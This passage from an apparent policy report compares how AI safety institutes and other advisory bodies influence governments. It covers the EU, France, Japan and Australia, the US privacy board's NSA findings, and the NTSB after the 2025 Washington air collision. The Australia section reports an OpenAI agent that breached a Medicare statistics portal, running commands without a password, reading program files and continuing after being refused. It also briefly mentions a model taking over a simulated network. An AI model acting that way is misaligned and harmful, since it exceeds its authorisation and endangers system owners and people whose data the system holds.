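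The supervisor (EDPS) used its right mainly to contest other gaps in the law. In *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), it and the board of national data protection authorities (EDPB) expressed "serious concerns" about an exclusion for international police cooperation. They feared that European police could get around the Act by relying on high-risk systems operated abroad.

The EDPS's *Opinion 44/2023 on the Proposal for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) repeated the request to remove that exclusion. It also opposed exemptions for high-risk systems already in use and for AI in the EU's large police and migration databases. But its chapter on the scope of the law does not discuss defence or national security, although the Council had adopted an exclusion for both ten months earlier. The supervisor may have considered the subject outside its remit, or thought it had a better chance of getting the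 other exemptions removed.

The European Data Protection Supervisor got part of what it wanted. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, kept the exclusion for police cooperation with foreign partners, but only if the partner provides adequate safeguards. It also gave AI already in the EU's large databases until the end of 2030 to comply. The supervisor had asked for a vote in the new body that would coordinate national authorities, and had offered to run its secretariat. The Act made the supervisor an observer and gave the secretariat to the AI Office.

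The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) became the authority that supervises AI in the EU's own institutions, as the Commission had proposed from the start. Digital Watch's *EDPS frames safe AI as Europe’s next big idea* describes how it is mapping the AI systems those institutions use. This role gave it no authority over the security agencies of national governments.

The campaigners attacked the exclusion itself. EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) called for an end to blanket exemptions, and for risk assessments of military and security systems before and during their use. An opinion article in EUobserver, *The AI Act should not contain exemptions for 'national security'*, called on the Commission and Parliament to undo the Council's text, but they failed to do so. After two years of lobbying, ECNL claimed one success, a rule that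 public bodies must assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it. Parliament also wanted this rule, so the campaigners' share of the credit is uncertain. Security agencies need not make the assessment when the exclusion applies.

### France: close to the security officials

France set up INESIA, its institute for AI evaluation and security, in January 2025. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise steer it. The SGDSN serves the prime minister and coordinates security policy across ministries. INESIA is a network with no legal identity of its own. Its members are the cyber security agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses online platforms.

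Because ANSSI is part of the SGDSN, it can report a worrying result from its laboratory to the prime minister's security staff without going through another ministry. A minister told the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the SGDSN, ANSSI and the enterprise directorate were contributing to work on cyber and AI threats under the armed forces minister. These offices are behind INESIA, but she did not mention the institute itself in that passage.

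The arrangement also creates conflicts of interest. The SGDSN helps to steer the institute and would be among the first to receive an awkward finding about a security agency's use of AI. It could keep the finding secret, for good reasons or to avoid embarrassment. The economy ministry has a different conflict, because it wants French AI companies such as Mistral to succeed. Neither office is publicly known to have suppressed a result.

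INESIA has no known output that changed a ministry's policy. The nearest example comes from its member ANSSI (2025), which used an analysis of cyber risks to AI for a crisis exercise linked to the Paris AI summit. ANSSI had prepared the analysis with Inria, LNE, PEReN, the data protection authority and AMIAD, the armed forces ministry's AI agency, and nineteen countries signed it. The exercise aimed to spread good practice for attacks on AI systems and to explore how organisations could share information about serious incidents.

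All four members of INESIA worked on the same document as the defence ministry's AI specialists. This is closer cooperation than any on record between the US centre and the Pentagon over Claude. But ANSSI could have organised the work without INESIA, and the analysis does not show that the armed forces changed how they buy or use AI.

### Japan: a council of ministries

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. It has no power to compel companies or ministries. A liaison council led by the Cabinet Office connects it to public research institutes and about ten ministries and agencies, including the defence ministry, the National Police Agency and the National Security Secretariat.

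The council lets ministries discuss the institute's priorities, bring it their problems and hear its results. A defence official can therefore learn about a new test without a special agreement like the one between UK AISI and Britain's defence laboratory. But, as with TRAINS, the defence ministry's seat does not give the institute a say in choosing weapons. A council with so many members may also favour advice that nobody objects to.

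In May 2025 the Japanese government adopted a guideline from the Digital Agency, a member of the council, on how ministries should buy and use generative AI. The guideline included purchasing checklists for officials and an instruction that each ministry appoint a chief AI officer. Eight months earlier, the institute had published guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems, so it was well placed to influence the checklists. But the Digital Agency also had its own reasons to write such rules, so it is uncertain how much influence the institute had.

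Ministries also influenced the institute, which built its evaluation guide around principles from a guideline for businesses that the economy and communications ministries had issued in April 2024. This probably made the guide easier for ministries to accept, but it also makes their agreement weak evidence that the institute changed their minds.

### Australia: who heard about the Medicare breach

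Australia put its AI Safety Institute in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources in early 2026. The institute faced an early test a few months later, when an AI agent broke into a government website.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried to get unpublished data from a national health institute and failed. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

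The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. They show when each office heard about the breach:

| Date in 2026 | Who learned of the breach |
|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, during a review of past tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
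| 11 September | The agency's cyber staff found the email |
| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the signals intelligence agency |
| 17 September | Advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services |
| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and other ministers, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute |

The institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email and four days after ASD did. On 19 September an adviser in Gallagher's office asked Garrett McDonald, the head of cyber security at Services Australia, whether he had involved the institute. He replied that he had not, because his staff had concentrated on confirming the problem, fixing it and looking for other damage. The adviser suggested briefing the institute on the Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager,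 Kate Conroy, contacted McDonald soon afterwards.

This does not show that officials distrusted the institute, since the prime minister's office and the cyber coordinator heard about the incident on the same day. Services Australia had also rated the incident as low-impact. The agency needed people who could examine a server and fix the vulnerability, and ASD had them. The institute's expertise would have been more useful for working out why the agent kept going after the website refused it, and whether other agents would do the same. The early messages that Information Age quoted are mostly about the server, the briefing of ministers and the risk that OpenAI would announce the breach first.

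The adviser's remark suggests that the institute had some influence just by existing. Officials expected to have to explain when they had told the institute, which gave them a reason to tell it. Payman's request then made the answer public.

ASD, the most prominent outside agency in the response, contacted OpenAI on 16 September, helped arrange a call with the company's security team and, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, assisted the forensic investigation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September and set up a taskforce to review how the government handles such incidents. He told OpenAI's Sam Altman that the company had taken "way too long" to report it. OpenAI attributed the delay between finding and reporting the breach to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI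 took ‘way too long’*.

The breach may also affect legislation. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing Australia's ABC, reported that the government planned to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027. The investigation's findings would help shape national standards. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said the breach had confirmed the government's existing priorities, so it may have sped up the bill more than it changed the content. The institute could advise on the standards, but there is no public sign that it has altered the bill or led any part of the response.

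### The four placements compared

| Body | Host | Legal powers | Route to defence and intelligence | Documented effect on a ministry's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Supervises model providers; the Commission can fine them | None over excluded uses; repairs to civilian models may reach armies | None found |
| INESIA, France | Network steered by the SGDSN and the economy ministry | None of its own | Through the SGDSN and ANSSI | None found |
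| AI Safety Institute, Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | Defence and security officials sit on its council | Possibly the 2025 guideline on generative AI; its share is unproven |
| AI Safety Institute, Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None known | No formal route found | None found |

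## The US privacy board and the NSA's phone records programme

None of the four AI bodies in Europe, Japan and Australia has a documented effect on an intelligence agency. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member American advisory body, has a better claim to having influenced one. In January 2014 it recommended that the government end the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, and in June 2015 Congress passed a law ending it. But the board had no power to stop the programme, and several other causes were also pushing Congress to end it.

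### Access to secrets, but no power to command

The board grew out of the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress first put it inside the president's Executive Office, then made it an independent agency in 2007. Its members serve staggered six-year terms, and no more than three may come from the same party. They review the government's actions against terrorism and advise it on protecting privacy and civil liberties.

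The board's members also hold security clearances and have a legal right to see agencies' secret files. For its phone records study, the board received classified briefings from the NSA, the CIA and the FBI, and watched the NSA demonstrate the programme. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), it also read secret opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court), which approves intelligence surveillance.

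The NSA did not have to follow the board's advice but could not rewrite it. The board let the intelligence agencies check its draft on the programme's effectiveness for factual errors, without showing them the conclusions. Officials reviewed the report for classified material, and the board said none of the resulting changes affected its analysis. The US centre did not have the board's control over its findings in 2026, when the administration told it to stop publishing.

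The board was barely operating when the first Snowden story appeared in June 2013. It had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman, David Medine, had taken office only days before the story. A week after the story, thirteen senators asked the board for an unclassified report. Its four part-time members had already chosen a different surveillance law as a priority, and their report mentions no earlier plan to study the phone records. Without the leak, they might not have examined the programme.

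### What the NSA collected

Section 215 of the Patriot Act allowed the FBI to ask the FISA court for business records relevant to an investigation. From 2006 the court let the NSA use it to collect nearly all the call records of certain telephone companies. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

An analyst began with a "seed", usually a phone number that the NSA had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. The analyst could then look up every number in contact with the seed, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of that second group. Each step is called a hop. If every number has 75 new contacts, the second hop reaches 75 × 75 = 5,625 numbers and the third reaches 421,875. Most of those numbers would belong to people with no connection to terrorism.

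### Testing the claimed benefit

Officials had defended the NSA's surveillance with a list of 54 cases in which it had supposedly helped. Only 12 involved the telephone records. The board reviewed those 12, using classified material, and asked what investigators had learned from the records that they did not already know and could not have found out another way.

In the investigation of Najibullah Zazi's 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, the NSA's database produced a new phone number for one of his accomplices. Officials could therefore truthfully say that the programme had contributed, although the FBI already knew about the accomplice.

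The strongest evidence for the programme was the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. The board accepted that the records had arguably helped to identify him before he was a suspect. It found no other such case in seven years. Moalin was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without the records.

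The board identified no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Where the records had helped, they had mostly supplied extra contacts for known suspects or shown that a foreign plot had no American connection. The FBI could usually get information about those contacts itself. Ruling out an American connection could save investigators time, but the majority of the board doubted that this justified collecting almost everyone's records.

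This is a much better test than counting the investigations that used the database, but it judges the programme only by past cases. Rachel Brand, one of the two members who dissented, argued that a preventive programme might prove useful only in the next large plot, when analysts would need to search several companies' records at once. Elisebeth Collins Cook also thought the majority defined success too narrowly. The programme's meagre results over seven years still count against it, but they cannot rule out a rare case in which it would have been vital.

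### A split over the law

The board divided three to two on whether the programme was legal. Medine, James Dempsey and Patricia Wald found that Section 215 did not authorise it. The NSA collected the records before anyone had connected them to a particular investigation, and the majority thought that calling all of them "relevant" left the word with no limit. The companies had to hand over new records every day, although the law seemed to cover only records they already held. The section also gave powers to the FBI, not the NSA.

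Board members Brand and Cook thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable because FISA court judges had repeatedly accepted it. They wanted the programme to continue with tighter safeguards. The majority recommended ending it. Investigators could then still ask companies for particular records under other laws. In the meantime, the board wanted the NSA to trace calls no more than two hops from the starting number and to delete records after three years instead of five.

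Medine presented the findings to the House Judiciary Committee on 4 February 2014 (*Statement of David Medine*). The Senate Judiciary Committee held its own hearing eight days later. The hearing record, the U.S. Senate's *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, contains separate written answers from the board's majority and from Cook, so legislators who wanted to keep the programme could also cite a board member.

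### The route to the USA FREEDOM Act

The order of events shows how much was already under way when the board reported:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2013 | The Guardian reveals the programme |
| October 2013 | Legislators introduce the first USA FREEDOM Act, which would end bulk collection |
| December 2013 | President Obama's own review group recommends that the government stop storing the records |
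| 3–8 January 2014 | The board sends the White House a near-final draft and meets Obama |
| 17 January 2014 | Obama limits searches to two hops and calls for an end to the programme in its existing form |
| 23 January 2014 | The board publishes its report |
| 7 May 2015 | A federal appeals court rules that Section 215 does not authorise the programme |
| 1 June 2015 | Section 215 expires |
| 2 June 2015 | Obama signs the USA FREEDOM Act |

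The leak was the one indispensable cause, because it prompted the public argument, the lawsuit that led to the appeal ruling, and the requests to the board and the review group. The expiry date also mattered a great deal, because Congress could have ignored critical reports for years but had to vote on Section 215 by June 2015 or let it expire. Supporters of bulk collection could not get the Senate to extend the law unchanged, and the ruling in May made such an extension harder to defend.

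Obama's review group has the strongest competing claim to credit for the Act. It too had seen secret material, and it concluded before the board did that the phone records were not essential to preventing attacks. Its proposal also looks more like the final law. The review group had proposed leaving the records with the companies or another private body, while the board's majority had seen no need for a special replacement. The Act ended the NSA's bulk collection but set up a replacement in which the companies kept the records and the NSA could request those within two hops of an approved seed.

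The board gave legislators a second verdict on the programme's value from people with access to the secret evidence. This probably made it difficult for officials to argue that critics would think differently if they knew more. The board also set out a detailed case that the programme was illegal. The appeals court later ruled the same way on much the same grounds and cited the board's report, though the judges might well have done so without it.

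The two-hop limit is the most plausible specific effect the board had on the NSA. The timing fits, since the White House received the board's draft recommendations two weeks before Obama announced the limit. But the board had briefed White House staff in December, while they were considering their own changes, so the idea may have come from either the board or the White House. An internal White House draft from November 2013 would help to settle whose idea it was.

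The Act also let the FISA court appoint independent advisers to argue against the government, and both the board and the review group had wanted something similar. There is some evidence that these advisers matter. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) describes how one of them warned the court that checks on people entering the country could expose Americans' identities. Limits on sharing those identities followed. The article says the limits may go too far, which at least suggests that they have an effect.

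Congress would therefore probably have ended bulk collection without the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, though perhaps with a weaker case against the programme's usefulness. Later experience supported the board's scepticism. The NSA shut down the replacement programme in 2019, and the board's 2020 review found that it had been lawful but had produced only 15 intelligence reports at a cost of about $100 million.

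### The programme the board accepted

In July 2014 the board reported on Section 702, the surveillance law its part-time members had chosen to review before the leaks. The law lets the government target foreigners abroad and collect the content of their emails and calls with the help of American companies. The government also collects Americans' messages to and from those foreigners.

The board judged the results of Section 702 more favourably than those of the phone records programme, because in about 30 cases Section 702 had given investigators their first lead to a terrorist or a plot. It found the core of the programme lawful and valuable, but thought that the amount of Americans' communications involved, and the searches for them, came close to the constitutional limit. It made ten recommendations, including clearer written reasons for choosing targets and tighter rules for searches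 about Americans. Medine and Wald wanted stronger protection for Americans than the full board supported.

Civil liberties groups found this report much more disappointing than the first. But the contrast makes the phone records finding more credible, because it showed that the board would endorse a surveillance programme when the evidence supported it. It also makes the two reports' influence harder to compare, because agencies can accept small adjustments to a programme they are keeping far more easily than a recommendation to end one.

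### Counting 22 recommendations

The two reports contained 22 recommendations, 12 in the first and ten in the second. In its 2016 assessment, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board called the administration and the intelligence agencies responsive, but noted that nine recommendations were unfinished or only partly in effect. That leaves at most 13 complete, or 59 per cent. In its later *Recommendations Assessment Report*, the board counted ten recommendations from the phone records report as complete.

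The board judged the success of its own work and decided when a recommendation was complete. Its staff prepared much of the later report with only two board members, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc. According to a footnote, the conclusions should not be attributed to the three members who joined afterwards.

Independent auditors could have checked the count, but it would still have measured agreement with the board rather than the board's influence. The end of bulk collection counts as one success, though legislators had introduced a bill to end it before the board reported. The release of a court opinion also counts as much as the closure of a national database.

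The agencies could carry out more of the board's recommendations while still failing on the main one. A year after the first report, the NSA was still collecting the records, although Obama could have ended the collection without waiting for Congress. The Intercept (2015) also reported that the agencies had not carried out the recommendation to develop a way to measure whether their counterterrorism programmes worked. Such a method would have let later overseers repeat the board's most useful test.

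### Three dismissals and a lost quorum

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, a White House official told LeBlanc and Felten to resign within two days or lose their jobs. Felten is the computer scientist who had helped review NIST's handling of the NSA's random number generator. He and LeBlanc refused, and Trump removed them along with the board's third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin. That left one active member, the Republican Beth Williams, according to Just Security's *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. The board needs three members for a quorum.

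The board's remaining staff published a report on Section 702 in April 2026 that found better compliance with the rules and made a strong case for renewing the law. FBI searches about Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. Volokh's account mentions two criticisms, both about too little surveillance: reforms might be discouraging FBI agents from making proper searches, and agencies might not be checking travellers as fully as Congress intended. The staff may be right on both points, but the dismissals had removed the Democrats who might have disagreed in public, as Brand and Cook had in 2014.

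The favourable report did not secure the renewal of Section 702 either. The law lapsed in mid-June and was still out of force in late July. According to CBS News' *Senate confirms Jay Clayton as Trump's next intelligence chief*, renewal failed because Trump chose a temporary intelligence director with no intelligence experience, which led Democrats to abandon a deal.

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025, arguing that the dismissals were meant only to deprive the board of a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy. In May Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them. The statute did not expressly protect members from dismissal, but he thought it implied that protection because it set up the board to be independent and expert, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

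The appeals court suspended his order on 1 July. In the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three judges wrote that courts infer protection from dismissal only for bodies that decide cases, whereas this board analyses and advises. They also declined to keep the members in place just to preserve the quorum. The court then paused the appeal until the Supreme Court decided whether Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

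On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could. It left room for a narrow exception for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", as quoted in the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). The privacy board's members could plausibly argue that it fits this description because it only gives advice. But they would first have to show that Congress protected them from removal, and the board's advisory role makes that harder. Where a statute doesn't mention such protection, the D.C. Circuit infers it only for bodies that decide cases.

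Their lawyer addressed that question when the appeals court heard the case in November 2026, arguing that Congress signalled its intention when it took the board out of the Executive Office and deleted the clause that let the president dismiss members at will (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The deletion is good evidence that Congress wanted the board to be more independent, but the judges had said in 2025 that a statute must restrict dismissal in very clear words. The court had not ruled by the end of November.

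A victory in the lawsuit would come too late to restore the old board. Felten's term was due to end about a week after Trump removed him, and Walton's order would have let him stay only until January 2026. Franklin did not join the suit. LeBlanc could return and serve until January 2028, but he and Williams would be one member short of a quorum until the Senate confirmed another member nominated by the president.

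## The US accident investigator and the Army after the 2025 Washington air collision

Like the privacy board, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can't give orders. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and the most serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It is independent of the Transportation Department, whose Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules for civil flying. The NTSB also hears appeals from pilots and mariners who face action over their licences. It cannot make safety rules and, according to NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, can only make recommendations and press for their adoption.

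In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington. The FAA acted on the National Transportation Safety Board's first recommendations within three days. In November 2026 Congress was still arguing over what equipment military aircraft should have to carry.

### Who has to answer the board

The board's investigators have a legal right to enter an accident site and inspect the wreckage. It also publishes its evidence and questions officials in public, as it did for three days in summer 2025 during its inquiry into the collision.

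The board's most unusual protection is that the U.S. Code requires the transportation secretary to answer each of its recommendations in writing within 90 days. The secretary must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable for what it accepts and detailed reasons for what it refuses. The board puts the replies in a free public database. Each year the secretary must also send Congress a list of the recommendations on airlines that the department has refused or not yet completed, and explain any missed deadlines.

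When the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finished its inquiry into the collision, it sent 33 recommendations to the FAA, eight to the Army and five to the Pentagon's Policy Board on Federal Aviation. The letters, collected in NTSB (2026), all close by saying that the NTSB "would appreciate a response within 90 days". The statute that requires a response applies only to the transportation secretary, who oversees the FAA, and not to the Army. Outsiders would also struggle to verify most of what the NTSB asked of the Army, such as yearly transponder checks and monitoring of flight data, because the work is internal.

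### The collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, American Airlines flight 5342 from Wichita was about to land at Reagan National Airport with 64 people on board. An Army Black Hawk with a crew of three was flying down the Potomac River for one pilot's annual evaluation. The two aircraft collided half a mile from the airport at about 278 feet, killing all 67 people. The helicopter should have stayed below 200 feet, according to Michigan Public (2025).

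Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told senators how the collision happened (Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). About 90 seconds before the crash, one controller was handling 12 aircraft, including both the airport's planes and passing helicopters. He told the Army crew that the jet was circling to a different runway, but poor reception cut out the word "circling". When he then told them to pass behind the jet, someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of the instruction. The instructor on board the helicopter twice told the controller that the crew had the jet in sight.

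The board listed the FAA's failures first in its statement of causes. The agency had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed the route or the available data, and had not acted on earlier recommendations to reduce the danger. The Army also had not made sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be, which led the crew to fly too high (NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*).

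Most of the later dispute concerned a system called ADS-B. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and ADS-B In receives other aircraft's broadcasts and shows them to the pilot. Civil aircraft in crowded airspace already had to carry ADS-B Out, but not ADS-B In. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reports that the helicopter was not using ADS-B Out because of security concerns, although it was only on a training flight. The jet had no ADS-B In. In AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act*, the pilots' union cited a board finding that ADS-B In would have given the airline crew about a minute to find the helicopter instead of 19 seconds.

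### Three days to close a route

On 11 March 2025, six weeks after the crash and before finishing its final report, the board issued two urgent recommendations. It asked the FAA to ban helicopters from about four miles of the river route whenever planes were using the runway that flight 5342 had been approaching, and to find the helicopters another route.

The near-miss figures behind the recommendations were stark. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the board counted 15,214 occasions on which a helicopter and a commercial plane near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The airport handled 944,179 commercial flights in that time, so there was one such event for roughly every 62 flights:

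944,179 ÷ 15,214 ≈ 62

That count includes many pairs that were probably in no danger, since pilots a nautical mile apart may see each other clearly. The more alarming figure is a narrower count of 85 cases, about two a month, in which the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. ALXnow's *NTSB recommends permanent changes to DCA helicopter routes after fatal crash* (2025) adds that in over half of the encounters reviewed from 2011 to 2024, the helicopter may have been above its permitted height.

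Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy accepted the recommendations within hours, according to CNS Maryland's *On NTSB recommendations, FAA closes helicopter route near DC airport* (2025). On 14 March the FAA permanently closed that stretch of the route, whichever runway was in use, and restricted non-essential helicopter flights around the airport (FAA, 2025). This went further than the board had asked, though the FAA kept exceptions for presidential transport, medical emergencies and urgent police work.

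In its statement, the FAA credited the board's recommendations, and the closure matches them closely. After 67 deaths the agency would have struggled to leave the route as it was, so the board probably influenced how quickly and permanently the FAA closed it more than whether the FAA acted. Duffy conceded that the government could have seen the danger earlier. "The data was there," he said, but nobody had analysed it effectively (WTOP's *NTSB makes urgent recommendation to partially shut down helicopter route* (2025)).

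The closure also changed where Army helicopters could fly, because the FAA controls the airspace they share with airliners. The board had no authority over the Army, but it had persuaded the FAA, which could restrict the Army's flights.

### A clause in the defence bill

After the crash, transport officials also required military aircraft around Washington to use ADS-B. In December 2025, Section 373 of the annual defence bill threatened to weaken that requirement. It said that military helicopters on training flights near the capital must warn nearby aircraft of their position, but it did not specify ADS-B. A military department could waive the warning if the transportation secretary agreed.

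In a letter to the armed services committees on 10 December, Homendy called the clause "an unacceptable risk to the flying public" and accused its supporters of "inviting history to repeat itself", as quoted by Vertical. The House passed the bill the same day by 312 votes to 112. Senator Maria Cantwell complained about the clause, "We don't even know who stuck it in" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Who Thinks It's a Good Idea?*).

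The Republican and Democratic leaders of both armed services committees defended the clause, pointing out in KSJD's *NTSB warns that defense bill could undermine aviation safety changes* (2025) that it required a position warning and gave the transportation secretary a say over waivers. The two sides were using different baselines. The clause was stricter than the rules before the crash, which had let the Black Hawk fly without broadcasting its position, but looser than the safeguards officials had introduced since. Homendy's argument was stronger, because those later safeguards were what the clause would affect.

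The clause stayed in the defence bill despite her objections, and the bill became law later that month. The board had no right to be consulted on it, and the committees had already settled the text when she wrote her letter.

### The ROTOR Act and one missing vote

The board's allies had more success with the ROTOR Act, a separate bill that Senator Ted Cruz had introduced in July 2025 with Cantwell as co-sponsor. It would require aircraft that already carry ADS-B Out to carry ADS-B In as well by the end of 2031, and would narrow the exceptions that let military aircraft fly without broadcasting their position. The victims' families and the pilots' union campaigned for it. The Senate passed it without opposition on 17 December, a week after Homendy's letter.

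The Pentagon endorsed the bill that month. Homendy supported it at a hearing in February. Cruz asked her whether the collision would have happened if the bill had already been law, and she replied, "No, it wouldn't have occurred" (Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026)).

On 23 February 2026, the day before the House voted, the Pentagon withdrew its endorsement of the ROTOR Act. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department still supported the bill's aims. But he said the Senate's version left out changes the two sides had discussed and would create "significant unresolved budgetary burdens and operational security risks". Senators Cruz and Cantwell answered that the bill had exceptions for certain classified flights, according to Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?*.

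House leaders had brought up the bill under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The vote was 264 to 133, one short of the 265 needed to pass.

The vote was close enough that the Pentagon's reversal could easily have decided it, but so could several other things. Sam Graves, who chairs the House transportation committee, called ADS-B an "emerging technology" and said there were still technical barriers to fitting the receivers to 5,500 airliners. Other members objected to the cost to airlines. Only days earlier, Graves and his colleagues had introduced a rival bill, the ALERT Act, which gave members a way to vote against ROTOR without appearing to oppose air safety. Doug Lane, who lost his wife and son in the crash, thought the timing was meant to "scuttle" the Senate's bill (WTOP's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026)).

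### How the board changed the rival bill

The ALERT Act's sponsors said it addressed the board's 50 recommendations. The board disputed this in a published side-by-side comparison, and its members told the House committees in a formal letter that many provisions fell short. The bill did not clearly require ADS-B In, and Homendy thought its limits on when the military could switch off its equipment were too weak.

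The committees amended the bill in March. The board then said that the actions required by the amended bill would, once completed, address its recommendations, and the House passed the bill in April by 396 votes to 10 (CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*). This is good evidence of the board's influence because the original text, the board's objections and the amended text are all public. But the families and senators were pressing for similar changes, so the board was not solely responsible for them. Its published comparison made it hard for the sponsors to keep claiming that the board supported the original version.

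The amended bill required collision-prevention technology on military aircraft by 2031, with exceptions for fighters, bombers, drones and other special-mission aircraft. The board accepted these terms, but its allies objected. The families still opposed the bill, saying that some of the technology was not ready to buy and that Congress would face pressure to postpone the deadline. Cruz said the bill failed to close the loopholes that let the military "fly blind in congested airspace".

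On 17 November 2026 the leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees agreed in principle that civil aircraft with ADS-B Out must also carry ADS-B In. The armed services committees were still negotiating the rules for military aircraft, according to Walsh (2026) in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. Part of the disagreement is about who will supervise the military. Cantwell and the pilots' union want the FAA involved, while the House armed services committee had drafted its part of the ALERT Act as a new chapter of military law. Neither bill had become law when the leaders announced their deal.

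### Where the civil regulator was slow too

The contrast between a quick civil regulator and a slow military is only partly right, as the board's main requests show:

| What the board wanted | Who could grant it | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopters off part of the river route | FAA | Done in three days, March 2025 |
| ADS-B In on civil aircraft | FAA or Congress | Recommended since 2008; agreed in principle |
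| No weakening of ADS-B rules for military training flights near Washington | Congress | Section 373 passed despite the board's objection |
| ADS-B In on military aircraft | Pentagon or Congress | Still under negotiation |

The FAA closed one route quickly after the crash, but for 17 years before it the agency had declined to require ADS-B In. In July 2026 its head, Bryan Bedford, said the agency could act on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from legislators (Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). Airlines, which have influence with the FAA and Congress, paid almost nothing for the route closure but would pay a great deal to fit receivers to thousands of aircraft. Cost therefore explains some of the delay that might look like military resistance.

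In September the board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 replies unacceptable, including the one on ADS-B In, so at most two-thirds satisfied it, according to figures from Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*. These are the board's own grades for one agency after one accident, and acceptance rates are weak evidence of influence in any case. The individual replies are more useful evidence. Because the FAA had to answer in writing on ADS-B In, the board could publicly reject its answer while legislators were negotiating over the same equipment. The Pentagon has no equivalent legal duty to explain its position to the board.

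### How much depended on the deaths

The rapid changes would very probably not have happened without the deaths. The board had recommended ADS-B In since 2008, and near misses had been accumulating for years before anyone was killed. The FAA had ignored recommendations to move helicopters away from the airport. The crash brought the board public attention and the support of the victims' families, whom legislators found difficult to refuse. The families organised the event outside the Capitol at which Cruz and Cantwell announced the November deal.

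The physical evidence also helped. Investigators had the wreckage, the flight paths and a cockpit recording precise enough to identify a 0.8-second interruption. They could tell senators how high the helicopter was and which words its crew had missed. Critics of the board's conclusions could dispute the remedy, but not that the aircraft had collided or where.

An AI safety body will rarely have evidence like this before a disaster. UK AISI's finding that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated network is more like the near-miss data, which had not been enough on its own to make the FAA act. An AI safety body also cannot count on recovering the equivalent of a flight recorder, because a company or an intelligence agency may hold the only logs.

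Deaths and clear evidence were not enough to settle which rules the military should follow. The FAA and the Pentagon were responding to the same crash and had the same findings. The Army's own investigation, released in October 2026, found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management" (Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026)), so the facts were no longer much in dispute. But the Pentagon still had its own security and budget objections, no duty to answer the board, and armed services committees willing to write separate rules for it.

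## Wildlife agencies, hydropower licences and other measured evidence

The Washington collision happened once, so nobody can tell how the FAA and Congress would have treated the accident board's advice if 67 people had not died. Dam licensing offers better evidence because one American commission has made the same kind of decision many times. In 1986 Congress strengthened the position of the wildlife agencies that advise the commission, so researchers could compare its decisions before and after the change.

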